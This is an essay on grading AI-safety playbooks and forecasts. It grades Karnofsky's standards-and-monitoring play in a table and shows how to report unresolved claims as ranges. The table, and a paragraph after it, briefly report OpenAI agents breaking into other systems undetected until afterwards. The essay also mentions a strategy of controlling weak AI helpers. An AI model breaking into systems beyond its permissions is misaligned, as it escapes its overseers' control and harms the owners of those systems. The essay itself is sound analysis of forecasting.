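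The claims most relevant to safety are among the hardest to grade. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* pointed out that the authors could check benchmarks and revenue rigorously, but nobody can grade the claim that a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong.

A retrospective on a strategy is closer to what a playbook's reader needs. *Have we already lost?* describes the plan that many AI safety researchers followed in 2024. To buy time, the plan relied on companies' voluntary promises to pause if their systems became too dangerous. Researchers would meanwhile develop AI systems capable enough to help with their work but weak enough to control, then use them to solve the remaining technical and political problems. They had put the least effort into working out how to do this last step. The author thinks the community largely carried out this plan. That makes its results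 more informative than those of a plan everyone ignored.

The author's verdict is mixed. Many of the policy plans failed, and the author admits being naive about them in 2024. Some of the more ambitious technical research has not succeeded, but less ambitious methods of aligning current models have worked better than the author expected. The author answers no to the question in the title. The author also helped propose the voluntary promises and now thinks they are unlikely to hold. The author deserves credit for saying so, but this is one person's assessment, written very quickly.

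### Grading standards and monitoring

Karnofsky's 2023 play on standards and monitoring depends on claims about circumstance, adoption, effect and outcome. The adoption claim needs two verdicts, because companies can accept rules without following them.

| Claim | Evidence by late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators can measure dangerous capabilities in time | OpenAI and Anthropic raised their ratings for biological dangers, but OpenAI learned that its agents had broken into other systems only after they had done it | Open |
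| Companies accept rules tied to the measurements | Twelve companies had published policies by December 2025 | Right |
| Companies keep those rules | Anthropic weakened its promise to pause | Wrong |
| The rules change what companies do when a test finds danger | OpenAI restricted Astra, but might have done so anyway | Open |
| The chance of a catastrophe falls | Nobody can observe this chance | Open |

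The raised ratings support the claim about circumstance, because they show that evaluators can detect some abilities early enough for a company to take them seriously. The July break-ins count against the claim, although they fell far short of a catastrophe. If a model passed its tests and then caused a catastrophe, the claim would be wrong. Years without a catastrophe would support it only weakly, since the models might never have been dangerous.

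Adoption is the most settled part. Companies did accept rules, though the retrospective describes most of the later policies as much less strict than Anthropic's. The general claim that companies keep those rules is wrong if even one leading company loosens them before they become inconvenient. The retrospective also calls it plausible that xAI has broken its own policy, but that is too uncertain to settle the question.

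Karnofsky had allowed for companies abandoning a standard, so none of this makes him wrong. He thought it plausible that the first companies to sign would draw in others. Others did follow, but governments were also asking companies for safety policies, so it is unclear how much influence the first signers had. A broken promise also doesn't show that he was wrong to recommend asking for one, since a request can be worth making even when it is unlikely to succeed.

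The most promising case for the claim about effect is OpenAI's decision to restrict Astra in August 2026, which a good standard would have required. To mark the claim right, a grader would need evidence, such as an internal email, that the standard caused the decision, because fear of an accident or bad publicity could have led OpenAI to do the same.

The outcome claim will remain open because we can observe only one history. A grader should still keep it in the table, since otherwise a reader may mistake the verdict on adoption for a verdict on the whole play.

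### Reporting the open claims

Suppose a playbook contains 40 claims. Twelve have resolved, and nine of those were right, so the record so far is 75%. The share of all 40 that turn out right could still be much lower or higher, and a grader can work out exactly how far:

Lowest possible share = right / all claims

Highest possible share = (right + open) / all claims

Nine of the 40 claims have come true and 28 are still open, so the final share of correct claims could end up anywhere from 22.5% (9/40) to 92.5% (37/40). The next table shows how this range narrows if three-quarters of the claims continue to come true.

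| Claims resolved | Right | Record so far | Range for all 40 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9 | 75% | 22.5% to 92.5% |
| 24 | 18 | 75% | 45% to 85% |
| 36 | 27 | 75% | 67.5% to 77.5% |
| 40 | 30 | 75% | 75% |

A reader who saw only the third column would think she knew as much after 12 claims as after 40. The range covers every possible outcome for the open claims, so it remains valid even if the easiest claims resolved first. Karnofsky's play has one claim right, one wrong and three open, so its range is 20% to 80%.

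She can narrow the range by estimating what share of the 28 open claims will come true. If she assumes 40% to 75%, the final share will be between about 51% and 75%. She should publish her assumption with the result, because people who know the subject may disagree with the assumption.

A grader must also be strict about what counts as resolved. *Situational Awareness* (2026) is a scorecard for a 2024 essay of the same name by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who predicted that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Of the eight claims it covers, the scorecard marks three as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. If the three on-track claims count as right, the final share of correct claims will be between 38% and 88%. But a claim that is on track can still fail, and counting those three as open lowers the bottom of the range to zero.

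The same method works for ambiguous verdicts. Counting every partly right claim as wrong gives the lowest share correct, and counting every one as right gives the highest. For the first three years of Kokotajlo's story, the range is 54% to 80%. The annual State of AI Report (2026) graded ten of its forecasts from the previous year as two hits, five partials and three misses, which gives a range of 20% to 70%. Over all 69 forecasts graded so far, the range is narrower, from 48% to 67%. The report grades its own forecasts and advises readers to treat the partials "with appropriate suspicion".

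### What authors can do in advance

Authors could prevent many of these disputes when they write. Every forecast in the State of AI Report names an event, a threshold and a deadline, usually about a year away. The authors never edit the wording after publication, and they give a one-line reason for each verdict so that readers can object.

An outside grader is better still, because forecasters then can't choose generous readings of their own questions. In December 2024, Cotra registered forecasts for 2025 in a survey run by Sage, which also decided how each question resolved. She reported on Planned Obsolescence that she had somewhat overestimated benchmark scores and greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue.

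If an author doesn't define a prediction precisely, someone else has to do so before it can be scored. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tries to make Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI precise enough to test. Using his own definition, he gives it about a 6% chance of coming true by early 2027. He gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but wishes it had also made intermediate predictions, so that readers could start checking before the final deadline.

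A playbook's author can keep the advice flexible and add a short list of claims that a grader can check. In June 2023, an author who recommended safety standards might have added these two:

- By 31 December 2025, at least ten companies will have published policies with conditions for halting development (60%).
- If a company's tests show before 2028 that a model exceeds a limit in its policy, the company will not release the model until it has added the safeguards the policy requires (70%). If no test shows this by then, the claim is void.

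METR found eight such policies in December 2025, so the first claim would have failed, with a Brier score of 0.36. The second claim includes a trigger and an expiry date, so a grader would know when to stop waiting. It would also resolve clearly if a company broke its policy, even though nobody could prove what the company would have done without one.

Authors should also decide in advance what would change a verdict. The scorecard in *Situational Awareness* does this for several claims. For example, the grader marked as wrong the prediction that openly available models would fall behind, but would reopen the question if they lagged by more than about 18 months for two generations in a row. The grader had more trouble with the prediction about AI researchers because it depends on whether AI has automated a "meaningful fraction" of research engineering by the end of 2027. The grader asked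 readers to help define that phrase before the deadline.

The outside grader should read the list before the author publishes it. If she can't tell what the author means by "safeguards", she can ask before either of them knows how the claim turns out.
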